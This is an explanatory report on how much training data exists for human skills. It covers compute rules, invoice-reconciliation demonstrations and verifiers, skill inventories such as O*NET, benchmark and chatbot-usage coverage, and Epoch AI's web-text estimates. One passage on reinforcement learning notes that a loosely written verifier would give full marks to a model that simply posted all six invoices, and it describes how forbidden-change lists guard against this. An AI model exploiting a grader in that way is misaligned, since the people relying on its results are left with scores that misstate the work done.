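# Training data for the full range of human skills: what exists, and how much deep learning needs

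## What training data is and how it can fall short

Training data is the collection of examples from which a machine learning system acquires its abilities. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, relies heavily on it. To teach a network to translate a sentence or fold a shirt, engineers give it examples and adjust it until its output resembles them, rather than writing rules for the task. What the system can do therefore depends a good deal on which skills people have recorded, and in what volume. Even within language, the best-recorded skill, performance tends to drop in languages that make up less of the training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Many skills are recorded less than any written language; plumbers, for example, rarely write down how they found a leak. Researchers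 and forecasters disagree about how much this matters for building systems that are competent at everything people do, largely because they disagree about how much data exists for each skill and how much deep learning needs.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a parameter, or weight. At the start of training the parameters are more or less random, and so is the output.

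For a language model, the training examples are text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, on average a little shorter than an English word. The model reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The text already contains the real next token, so a computer can measure how far off the prediction was, and this measure is called the loss. According to *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023), developers typically use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

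The computer then calculates the derivative of the average loss with respect to each parameter, meaning how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it and the text already contains the right answer. This is a large part of why ordinary text is convenient training data, and why skills that leave no text behind are harder to train.

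A simple rule gives the cost of all this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, shows where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find the adjustments takes about twice as many again. Two plus four is six. If developers go through the same data several times, each pass counts separately. (Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, so the rule runs low for very long passages.)

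Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters. A table in *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts its training data at 36 trillion tokens, so training it took 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations. The same table includes another model with 8 billion parameters, from DatologyAI, which was trained on 1 trillion tokens and therefore took a thirty-sixth of the compute.

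The rule for estimating compute needs a correction for "mixture of experts" models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Only the parameters used for each token count. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion for each token, so using the full 1.6 trillion would overstate the compute by a factor of about 33.

The rule also shows that training on more data takes more compute, even when the data is free. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when compute is fixed, parameters and tokens draw on the same budget. The compute used to train Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens would train a model twice its size on only 18 trillion. Developers choose the split with the help of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data.

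### What the data for one skill looks like

Developers train a model in stages, and the stages use different kinds of data. Reconciling an invoice is a good example because the task is small, routine and easy to check. Before anyone pays a supplier's bill, a clerk compares it with the purchase order, which lists the items ordered and their prices, and with the goods receipt, which lists what arrived.

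The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a vast general dataset. The material on invoices in that dataset is mostly prose: a textbook chapter on accounts payable, a company's expense policy, a forum complaint about being billed twice. Suppose one line reads "pay the invoice only if it agrees with the purchase order and the goods receipt". The model lowers its loss by giving a high probability to the last word, "receipt". Over many such lines it learns the vocabulary and the general rule, but it has not yet reconciled an invoice itself.

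A demonstration comes closer. This is a step-by-step record of someone performing the task, for the model to imitate. Srivastava (2026), in *CFAgentBench*, a set of test tasks in construction finance, prints one for a single invoice. It has five steps:

1. List the files in the document store and find the invoice.
2. Extract the invoice number (JSM-88421), the order number and the amount (14,350.00) from the PDF.
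3. Look up the project's commitments and confirm that the invoice matches one.
4. Create a draft bill in the accounting system, charged to the right job.
5. Draft an email that asks the project manager for approval, and stop there, without posting the bill.

Developers call training on such a record supervised fine-tuning, and it can use the same loss as before. The tokens are now actions, and the model learns to predict what a competent clerk would do next given everything on the screen so far. Most of what the model learns from the record, such as the order of the steps, which tool to use at each one, and when to stop, is not in the textbook. However, Srivastava's five steps are a reference solution written to test the grading software. Recording human experts at the same tasks is still on the project's to-do list.

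Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no record of the steps. The model attempts the task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. People have to supply the task, a place to practise it and the verifier. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a compact example that was built for testing models, but its format would also work for training them. The model gets six supplier invoices with their purchase orders and goods receipts, must post only the ones that match, and passes if the set of posted invoices is exactly right. A verifier that checked only whether the correct invoices had been posted would give full marks to a model that posted all six. Srivastava's verifier guards against this with two lists, one of changes that the model should make and one of changes that it must not. Any forbidden change or attempt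 to move money, even in the right amount, brings the score to zero however good the rest of the work is.

A more realistic task takes far more work to build. *Skill2Env* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes a quarterly reconciliation for a consultancy contract, with ten files in six formats, including a contract, two invoices, scanned receipts and a payments ledger. The files contain three hidden errors. The supplier charged eight days at €450 instead of the contract rate of €420, an overcharge of €240. It claimed €52 for a taxi when the receipt shows €39, an overcharge of €13. It also billed 26 days against a cap of 24, and the two extra days were worth €285 each, or €570. The errors total €823, so with 21% tax the supplier owes a credit of €995.83.

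Programmatic checks on the output files determine three quarters of the score, and a language model's grade for the written memo determines the rest. A model that missed the day cap would lose the points for both the list of corrections (weight 0.20) and the corrected totals (0.15). Its score would be at most 0.65, below the pass mark of 0.70, so it would fail even if it caught the other two errors. The team also used verifiers of this kind to select training data. A second model produced solutions to the generated tasks, and the team kept about 1,500 that scored above 0.9 as demonstrations for fine-tuning.

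The amount of data differs greatly between training stages. For Olmo 3, an open model family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion for everything after that, which is under 1% of the pretraining figure. The later data can still be expensive to produce, because a person or machine has to make each demonstration or verifier on purpose, whereas a pretraining token is usually copied from something written for other reasons. RL also uses more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two extra passes before training proper, one in which the model generates its attempt and one in which a reference copy reads it. Each extra pass adds two operations per parameter for each token, which raises the total from the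 usual 6 to about 10.

### Too little, not good enough, or missing

"We are running out of data" can mean several things that call for different remedies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three of these meanings in its essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and credits the breakdown to Herbie Bradley.

A quantity shortage is a lack of more of the same. The developer already holds some samples of the right kind and needs further ones, for example more text like Wikipedia's, or more RL coding environments at the present level of difficulty. (An RL environment is a simulated workplace or problem with tasks and a verifier.)

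In a quality shortage, the data includes examples of the skill, but their standard is too low. Forethought's examples of remedies include harder coding environments and expert-curated, step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. Deleting the bad examples also helps, and is sometimes enough to fix the shortage.

A coverage shortage means that the dataset has no examples of the skill at all. Forethought gives the example of operating the machines in a factory. In its subtler example, a developer may have many finished financial models in Excel but no record of an expert building one. The skill seems present because the dataset contains its products, but the process is missing. Invoices have the same problem. A company's archive may contain a million paid bills but no record of a clerk noticing that a taxi fare was wrong, and adding more paid bills would not supply one.

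The line between quality and coverage is less clear than the definitions suggest. Forethought treats a harder coding environment as a matter of quality, meaning a better example of a skill the model already has. Someone who counts "fixing a small bug" and "redesigning a large system" as separate skills would treat it as a matter of coverage, as the first example of a new skill. Coverage is a share of a list, so it depends on how finely the list divides skills.

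### How far each example goes

A dataset that is large enough for one learner may be far too small for another, because learners differ in sample efficiency, or how little data they need to reach a given level of skill. Forethought assumes that current AI needs much more data than a person to learn something new. Doing a task reliably is also harder than doing it once, so it may require more data. In Srivastava's tests of three open models, the strongest passed 67% of tasks on an average attempt but only 38% on all five attempts.

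Transfer is improvement at one skill that comes from training on another. For example, a model trained to reconcile invoices may get better at checking expense claims without having seen one. But skills do not always transfer. Forethought notes that a network trained on chess generalises badly to Go. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, masters both games with the same learning algorithm, but it has to train on each. A general learning algorithm therefore does not guarantee that what a network learns from one task will carry over to another.

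Forethought suspects that weak transfer and weak sample efficiency are intertwined, since both show up as poor performance where data is scarce, and it uses one name for the two. Separating them helps when counting data, because the degree of transfer determines how many skills need their own data. That number could range from none, if what a model learned from existing data transferred perfectly, to every skill on the list, if learning never transferred.

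Some toy arithmetic shows how much hangs on the cases in between. Suppose there are *S* skills, each of which takes *d* examples to learn from nothing, and suppose that learning the first removes a fraction *t* of what each of the others needs. The total is then

*d* × [1 + (*S* − 1)(1 − *t*)]

With 1,000 skills and no transfer, the total is 1,000*d*. Transfer of 90% reduces it to about 101*d*, and 99% to about 11*d*. Going from 90% to 99% therefore cuts the total by a factor of nine, so a modest error in measuring transfer can make the estimate badly wrong even if the data is counted carefully. This probably holds for real transfer too, although real transfer is much less even, strong between some pairs of skills and absent between others.

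General competence is the ability to perform, or quickly learn, nearly all the tasks that people can. Learning quickly matters because some tasks depend on private information. Srivastava points out that each construction company has its own private tables for matching jobs to cost codes, and that one subcontractor may appear in a company's systems under four identity numbers and three spellings. No public dataset will ever contain those tables, but a new clerk learns them on the job. A system that could do the same would need far less data in advance than one that had to know everything from the start, so sample efficiency matters after training as well as during it.

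An assessment of the data therefore starts by listing skills and counting what exists for each, separating items that record the skill from those that only describe it. It then estimates how much data each skill takes to learn, using human learners as a comparison. Reused data, machine-made data and new recordings of people at work would have to fill the gap between the two amounts. Evidence on transfer between skills then shows how far that gap shrinks, and whether enough data for general competence can be obtained.

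## Listing the skills the data would have to cover

Nobody has compiled a list of everything people can do, so anyone measuring coverage has to borrow a list made for another purpose. Labour departments list jobs to help people find work and training, and psychologists list mental abilities to explain why test scores differ. The choice of list strongly affects the result, because the same data can cover most of one list and only a small part of another.

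### Inventories of jobs and abilities

The US government's database of occupations, O*NET, breaks work down furthest. It lists 1,016 occupations and has detailed data on 923 of them. Release 31.0, from August 2026, has 18,838 task statements, or about 20 for each of those 923. Each statement is a single sentence. One task for credit analysts, for instance, is to analyse credit data and financial statements to judge the risk of a loan.

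O*NET's analysts also link each task to one or more of 2,087 "detailed work activities", such as writing computer code. These are grouped under 332 intermediate activities and 41 general ones. Each task belongs to one occupation, but an activity can recur across many, so the activities are closer to what most people mean by a skill. O*NET also lists 35 "skills", including critical thinking and social perceptiveness, but it gives only a score for each occupation. For example, it rates how much social perceptiveness a nurse needs without describing the situations that require it.

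O*NET has data from workers or occupational experts for 912 occupations (*What's New?*, 2026), so the lists reflect real work. But they lag behind changes in that work, since O*NET won't add remote work and digital collaboration to its list of working conditions until a future release.

The European Commission publishes a counterpart to O*NET called ESCO, which lists 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills in 28 languages. The skill total is not directly comparable with O*NET's 18,838 tasks because, as the European Commission's *Skills* page explains, ESCO can attach one skill to several occupations and its total includes items of knowledge. ESCO goes further than O*NET in naming skills that nearly every job assumes, though its scope is the European labour market. The European Commission's *Transversal skills terminology* (2021) sorts these skills into language, thinking, self-management, social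 and communication, life, and physical and manual skills.

Ability lists ignore jobs altogether. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and split this into ten abilities with equal weight:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
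- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups abilities by how people's test scores rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a fuller version of the theory, with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The broad abilities include smell, touch, body movement and specialised knowledge of a field. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They also leave the measurement of "economically valuable know-how" to others.

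A list of abilities is an awkward basis for counting data. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored nine or ten out of ten on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, areas where Hendrycks and colleagues say there is vast training data. It scored zero on storing long-term memories. More recordings might not fix that, and the researchers suggest adding a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. The list also groups abilities by how people differ. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, but a network's skills may cluster differently.

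All of these lists give little coverage to unpaid, social and everyday skills. Neither O*NET nor ESCO includes looking after one's own parents or settling an argument between flatmates. Some unpaid skills have close paid equivalents, such as dressing a toddler, which childcare workers also do. The nearest paid equivalents to comforting a friend after a funeral are much less similar. The ten abilities include social skill but split it up, with cognitive empathy under common sense, reading faces under image captioning, and working out what others believe under reasoning. Measuring coverage against any of these lists will therefore tend to overstate how much of human competence the data covers, because some of the skills that are worst recorded in the data are also missing from the list.

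### How much of the list agent benchmarks touch

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matches 72,342 tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to O*NET. An agent is a system that acts in an environment such as a web browser, observes the result and acts again. The team matched the tasks using two trees. The "domain" tree runs from 23 job families down to occupations and their tasks. The "skill" tree uses O*NET's work activities, in layers of 4, 9 and 41, because the team found O*NET's rated skills too abstract to match with concrete tasks.

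A path is a route from the top of a tree to the bottom, for example from "Information Input" through "Looking for and Receiving Job-Related Information" to "Getting Information". Coverage is then

*c*(*E*, *T*) = |*φ*(*E*)| / |*P*(*T*)|

where *E* is the set of benchmark tasks, *T* is the tree, *φ*(*E*) is the set of distinct paths that at least one task matches, and *P*(*T*) is the set of all paths. The number of tasks on a path makes no difference. WebShop, a benchmark of 12,251 online shopping tasks, has a domain coverage of 8.7%, which corresponds to 2 of the 23 job families. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from professional work, has only 220 tasks but covers 47.8%, or 11 families.

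A language model, GPT-5, received the wording of each task along with the whole tree and returned every path that seemed to fit. To save money, the team drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches stopped adding much coverage, which left 10,288 tasks to label. GPT-5 found a domain for 91.2% of them and a skill for 95.5%.

People then checked a sample of the labels by hand, but the paper gives two accounts of this check. In the main text, two annotators and the model agreed on 90.9% of domain labels and 89.3% of skill labels in a random sample of 90 tasks. In the appendix, three graduate students graded 20 tasks from each benchmark, and the figures are 92% and 93%. Roughly one label in ten is therefore doubtful, often because the task is vague, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing. Errors at that rate would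 barely affect the large imbalances the study found, but they could matter for a job family with few examples.

Together the benchmarks touched 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. These percentages match 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 work activities, so the team seems to have measured coverage near the top of O*NET, far above its thousands of individual tasks. Within the families that the benchmarks did reach, the examples piled up in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that rely heavily on computers got very little:

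| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The shares are out of 19,179 examples, so legal work has fewer than 60 across all 43 benchmarks. The total exceeds 10,288 presumably because one task can count towards several families. The skill tree has a similar imbalance, with tasks concentrated in getting information and working with computers. These activities account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each job by the activity's importance to it. Hardly any tasks involve interacting with other people, one of the four top-level categories.

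The 85.4% figure greatly overstates coverage. One example is enough to mark an activity as covered, but one example of negotiating a contract isn't enough data to teach negotiation. Many O*NET activities also don't specify whether the work is digital or physical, so a web search counts as full coverage of "getting information", even though a mechanic gets information by listening to an engine. Only two of the 43 benchmarks involve physical work. The team looked for more, but many robotics tests don't match O*NET's tasks because they consist of basic movements such as grasping, or specify the goal with a picture instead of words.

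Benchmarks are also only a proxy for training data. Developers try to keep test tasks out of training, because a score is meaningless if the model has seen the answers. Benchmarks probably understate how much training data some fields have. Law has few agent benchmarks but an enormous published literature, and companies may hold private training tasks that no public benchmark resembles. However, Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results, and anyone building an RL environment has the same incentive. Benchmarks are therefore probably a better guide to where practice environments are scarce than to where text is scarce.

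### How much of it records of AI use reach

Another source of data is what people already ask chatbots to do at work. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, searched 4,499,105 public conversations for real requests belonging to each of the 2,087 detailed work activities. They counted an activity as covered only if they found at least 50 requests for it.

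Checking every conversation against every activity would have taken 9.4 billion comparisons, so the team converted conversations and O*NET tasks into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. A quick search picked the 200 activities that looked most promising. For each task linked to those activities, a deeper search retrieved the 300 most similar conversations. Language models then reviewed the matches in six rounds, starting with the cheapest model. Further filters removed homework, jokes and requests that no text model could answer. When the team checked 50 of the remaining matches, 91% were right.

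This produced 50 or more requests for 143 activities, or 6.9% of the list. The search was designed to be quick, so it missed some. From trials with deeper searches, Wan and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive one would reach at most 806 activities, or 38.6%. The true figure could be much lower, because about 580 of those 806 come from applying the trials' success rate to activities that the team never searched in depth and that the quick search had ranked as least promising. For the remaining activities, the team had a language model play a worker and write the requests. This gives every activity a test but adds no record of anything a worker did.

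Even a complete archive of chatbot use would miss much of US work, because it would only record tasks that people bring to a chatbot. They cannot bring most physical work or live conversation, and Wan and colleagues found that privacy rules and companies' internal systems are also obstacles. Habit seems to matter too. Wan and colleagues estimated that a language model could save at least a quarter of the worker's time on each of 7,159 tasks, but 79% of those tasks had little or no recorded use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

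Two other studies had similar results. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers about which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26% of Claude use. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, matched public ChatGPT conversations to O*NET and found that 47% of the English ones related to work. Only 0.4% of occupations had ChatGPT use for at least three quarters of their tasks. An earlier study of Claude conversations put that share at about 4%, so it depends on which company's users are in the archive, but it is small in both studies.

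These archives also have a gap as training data. They record what the worker wanted and what the chatbot replied, but seldom how the worker would have done the job alone or what happened to the answer afterwards.

### How the answer changes with the fineness of the list

Software development ought to be a favourable case, since so much of it happens in public. O*NET gives software developers 17 tasks. Suppose a task counts as recorded if public data holds many examples of the work along with its stages or reasons, as partly recorded if the data shows mostly results, and as unrecorded if the work normally leaves no public trace. Three of the 17 would then come out roughly as follows:

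- **Modifying existing software to fix errors or improve performance: recorded.** Open-source projects keep every version of their code, often with a note on why it changed.
- **Developing or directing testing, programming or documentation: partly recorded.** Tests and manuals are public, but managers mostly direct the work in meetings.
- **Analysing users' needs to judge whether a design is feasible: partly recorded.** Feature requests are often public. The judgement about time and money usually is not.

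At a coarser level, all three fall under an entry that is plainly covered, either "working with computers" or the whole computing family. At a finer level, even the best-recorded work has gaps. Wan and colleagues had a language model act as a computer programmer and break one O*NET task, writing and revising programs, into steps, with a time for each. The example is a program for reconciling records, which is similar to the invoice task. The steps and times below are theirs, in shortened form, and the marks apply the same rough test as before.

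| Step | Minutes | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the product manager on what the program must do | 30 | Unrecorded | Private conversation |
| Read the existing code and find the relevant part | 45 | Unrecorded | Reading leaves no trace |
| Draw the overall design | 60 | Partly | Finished diagrams survive, rejected ones rarely do |
| Define the data formats and tables | 40 | Recorded | Public code keeps successive versions |
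| Write the core method and list unusual cases | 45 | Recorded | Plentiful in code, textbooks and forums |
| Split up the work and estimate the effort | 20 | Partly | Task lists are public, estimates less often |
| Walk colleagues through the design | 25 | Partly | Written reviews are public, spoken ones are not |
| Revise and publish the design document | 25 | Partly | Drafts are usually missing |

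The steps take 290 minutes in total. Recorded steps account for 85 of them (29%), partly recorded steps for 130 (45%) and unrecorded steps for 75 (26%). The task, which looked simply "covered" before it was split into steps, is therefore between 29% and 74% covered by time, depending on whether partial records count for nothing or in full. The breakdown was simulated rather than observed from a real programmer, and Wan and colleagues' filter discards some steps as belonging to other tasks. But any similar list would probably show the same pattern, because the parts of a job that take place in speech or in someone's head appear as separate entries only when the list is detailed enough.

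Real usage data shows the same effect on a larger scale. By Wan and colleagues' count, the Claude usage that Anthropic published in January 2026 covers 17.2% of O*NET tasks but roughly half of the detailed work activities. The conversations are the same in both cases. An activity counts as covered if any of its tasks does, and O*NET has 24,087 links between tasks and activities, or about 11.5 tasks per activity. If covered tasks were scattered at random, an activity with that many tasks would have a chance of

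1 − (1 − 0.172)<sup>11.5</sup> ≈ 0.89

of containing at least one. The observed half is well short of 89%, partly because some activities have only a few tasks and partly because use bunches up in certain kinds of work. Moving up a level hides gaps, then, but less thoroughly than chance alone would.

A finer list of skills does not necessarily mean that deep learning needs more data. With 90% transfer between skills, the toy formula from the previous section gives a total of 5*d* for O*NET's 41 general activities and about 1,885*d* for its 18,838 tasks, where *d* is the number of examples needed to learn one skill from nothing. The second total is about 377 times the first, but this assumes that *d* and the transfer rate are the same for both lists. A task is much narrower than a general activity, so *d* should be smaller, and neighbouring tasks resemble each other, so transfer should be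 stronger. Anyone who changes the list has to measure *d* and the transfer rate again.

How finely to divide the skills depends on transfer, since two tasks need separate entries only if learning one is not enough for the other. Nobody has measured this across all of O*NET. In practice, researchers have chosen a level at which they can match data reliably. Wan and colleagues first tried to sort conversations by individual task, but the matching was much less accurate and most tasks had too few conversations, so they used the 2,087 activities instead. That is probably the most useful level for a first count of the data, provided that an activity needs more than one example to count as covered and that nobody assumes the list includes everything people can do.

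## Counting the text that exists

Text is the easiest training material to count, because web pages are files whose length software can measure in tokens. But nobody seems to have sorted this text by O*NET activity, so the available totals cover all subjects together. They give an upper bound on how much text could contribute overall, but no figure for any single skill.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the stock

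*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of how much text people have put on the public web. It uses the size of Google's index to approximate the size of the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. It estimates the length of an average page from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on.

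| Step | Central value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Text per token | 4 bytes | 2 to 5 |
| Raw tokens on the indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |

Multiplying the central values gives a slightly lower total:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

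The published 510 trillion comes from simulations that drew each quantity from its range, and the range for the number of pages extends further above the central estimate than below it. The page count is also the least certain quantity, since its high value is twelve times its low value.

Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues relied on earlier experiments that filtered web text by different amounts and trained models on the remainder. In one, keeping a tenth of the raw crawl gave the best results. In another, a gentler filter removed about 30%. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

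More recent datasets fit that range fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl holds 130 trillion tokens of raw text, so the usable part should be between 13 and 52 trillion. Essential-Web, an open dataset covered by the newsletter Import AI (2025), has 24 trillion. *ReScraper* (2026) cleaned 17.69 billion tokens of English web text and kept 7.44 billion, or 42%. But the usable share also depends on the cleaning method. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, the company's English dataset has four times as many distinct real tokens as the earlier DCLM dataset, and a model trained on it does as well on a test of general knowledge as one trained on DCLM.

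The last correction goes the other way. Developers can train on the same text several times, with diminishing returns, and experiments suggested that this could be worth up to 3 to 15 times as much data. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at five, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make. Using 20% for quality and a factor of four for repetition, which are roughly the middles of the two ranges, the effective stock is

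510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 410 trillion tokens

Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate includes repeats. If each text is counted four times, there are only about 75 trillion tokens of distinct usable text.

Villalobos and colleagues also used the number of internet users to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in total over the years. The total is six times the figure for the indexed web because it includes posts and pages that search engines cannot reach.

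### How much of the stock developers use

Epoch AI's forecast compares this stock with the growth of training sets, which had increased by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Since that pace can't outlast the growth of compute, the team averaged it with a projection based on how much compute developers could afford. The projection assumes 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that an influential study had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Combined with the rule that compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, this gives

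tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6)

A run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations would then take about 410 trillion tokens. The team expected developers to reach that level in 2028, and gave an 80% chance that they would fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032, meaning that a single training run would process as many tokens as the effective stock contains. Developers could still train later models on the same text, but they could no longer keep increasing the amount.

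In the earlier, 2022 version of the forecast, high-quality text ran out by 2024. That version assumed that about half of good training data had to come from books, papers and similar curated sources, which gave a stock of 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could outperform such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of two to five. The estimate depends heavily on which text counts as usable, and that could change again.

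Training sets have grown since 2024, though disclosed ones are still far below 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models in 2025, including Qwen3-8B, on 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of figures from developers' reports. Alibaba Cloud gives the same total for the much larger Qwen3-Max. The electronics company Xiaomi reached 48 trillion with MiMo-V2.5. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on the next version, lists 48 trillion for the smaller model, with 26 trillion in a text-only stage and 22 trillion in a stage that also included images, video and sound. The larger model was trained on only 30 trillion.

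Several other developers have trained models on close to 30 trillion tokens. The delivery company Meituan used just over 35 trillion for LongCat-2.0, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat 2.0* (2026), and The Decoder gives 33 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 33.6 trillion over three stages, according to the reference page *MAI-1*. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* gives 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The compute figures below apply the rule to each model's active parameters.

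| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 48 | 15 | 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Qwen3 235B | 36 | 22 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| LongCat-2.0 | 35 | 48 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| MAI-Base-1 | 33.6 | 35 | 7.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 | 49 | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 | 40 | 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

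Small differences between these counts mean little, because developers split text into tokens differently. The tokenizer for Motif 3, another 2026 model, can merge several words into one token. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model's 12.5 trillion tokens of text would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers tested.

The largest American companies mostly keep their token counts private, but their compute gives some idea of what they could have used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from autumn 2025, reports that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and that outside estimates for the biggest run so far, by Elon Musk's company xAI, ranged from 10<sup>26</sup> to a doubtful 10<sup>27</sup> operations. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> on a model with 200 billion active parameters, the rule gives

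10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (6 × 200 billion) ≈ 83 trillion tokens

That is a little over a quarter of the effective stock, but slightly more than the 75 trillion tokens of distinct text. Such a run would probably have to repeat some text or use other kinds of data. The number of tokens also depends on the size of the model. The same compute could train a model with 56 billion active parameters, only slightly more than DeepSeek V4-Pro has, on 300 trillion tokens. So we can't rule out, from compute alone, that a private developer has already used as much text as Epoch AI thinks there is.

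Developers' disclosures suggest that the early end of the forecast was too early. Epoch AI took 10 trillion tokens as typical of the largest training sets in 2024, and growth of 2.4 times a year would bring that to about 58 trillion in 2026. Xiaomi's 48 trillion is fairly close to that, but almost half of it comes from the stage with images and sound. At the same growth rate, going from 48 trillion to 300 trillion would take about two more years, which is still consistent with Epoch AI's central date of 2028.

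A shortage of text doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown. According to Transformer, companies lacked the chips for much larger runs and had found that training models to reason gave similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, did not expect a new run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations before 2027. With the same ratio of tokens to parameters as in the 83-trillion-token example, a run of that size would take about 260 trillion tokens, nearly the whole stock. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says its data pipeline can already supply around 100 trillion tokens by including pages where text and images alternate.

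### Thin parts of a large total

A training set of 30 trillion tokens can still contain little text about a particular task. Divided equally among O*NET's 18,838 tasks, it would have about 1.6 billion tokens for each, but the text is not spread equally. If a millionth of it concerned some task, there would be 30 million tokens about that task, or a few hundred books, while a billionth would be 30,000 tokens, about the length of a novella.

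Languages are a useful case because software can recognise them, at least roughly, and count the text in each. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, includes a task with a pool of raw web text in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin (29% of the total), 95 million of Turkish (1.9%) and 12 million of Zulu (0.2%), so it has over 120 times as much Mandarin as Zulu. The pool was made for one experiment and has no English, so shares of the whole web would look different. The number of speakers doesn't explain all of the differences. The pool has three times as much Basque as Zulu, although Basque has fewer than a million speakers and Zulu has more than ten million.

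The corrections from Epoch AI's estimate leave little text for a small language. If 10% to 40% of the 12 million Zulu tokens are good enough to use, 1.2 to 4.8 million remain. Repeating them so that they are worth five times as much would bring the total to 24 million at best, still well below the raw amount of Turkish. Even the 12 million may be an overestimate, because software assigned each page to a language, and a page labelled Zulu may contain passages in English. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found mislabelled languages in several multilingual web collections.

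Models probably perform better in small languages than the shortage of text would suggest, because a model can learn chemistry from English and use some of it when answering in Zulu. It still needs Zulu text to learn the vocabulary and grammar, and any facts written down only in Zulu. Qwen3's training set covers 119 languages and dialects, with an average of about 300 billion tokens each, but the smallest probably have a tiny fraction of that.

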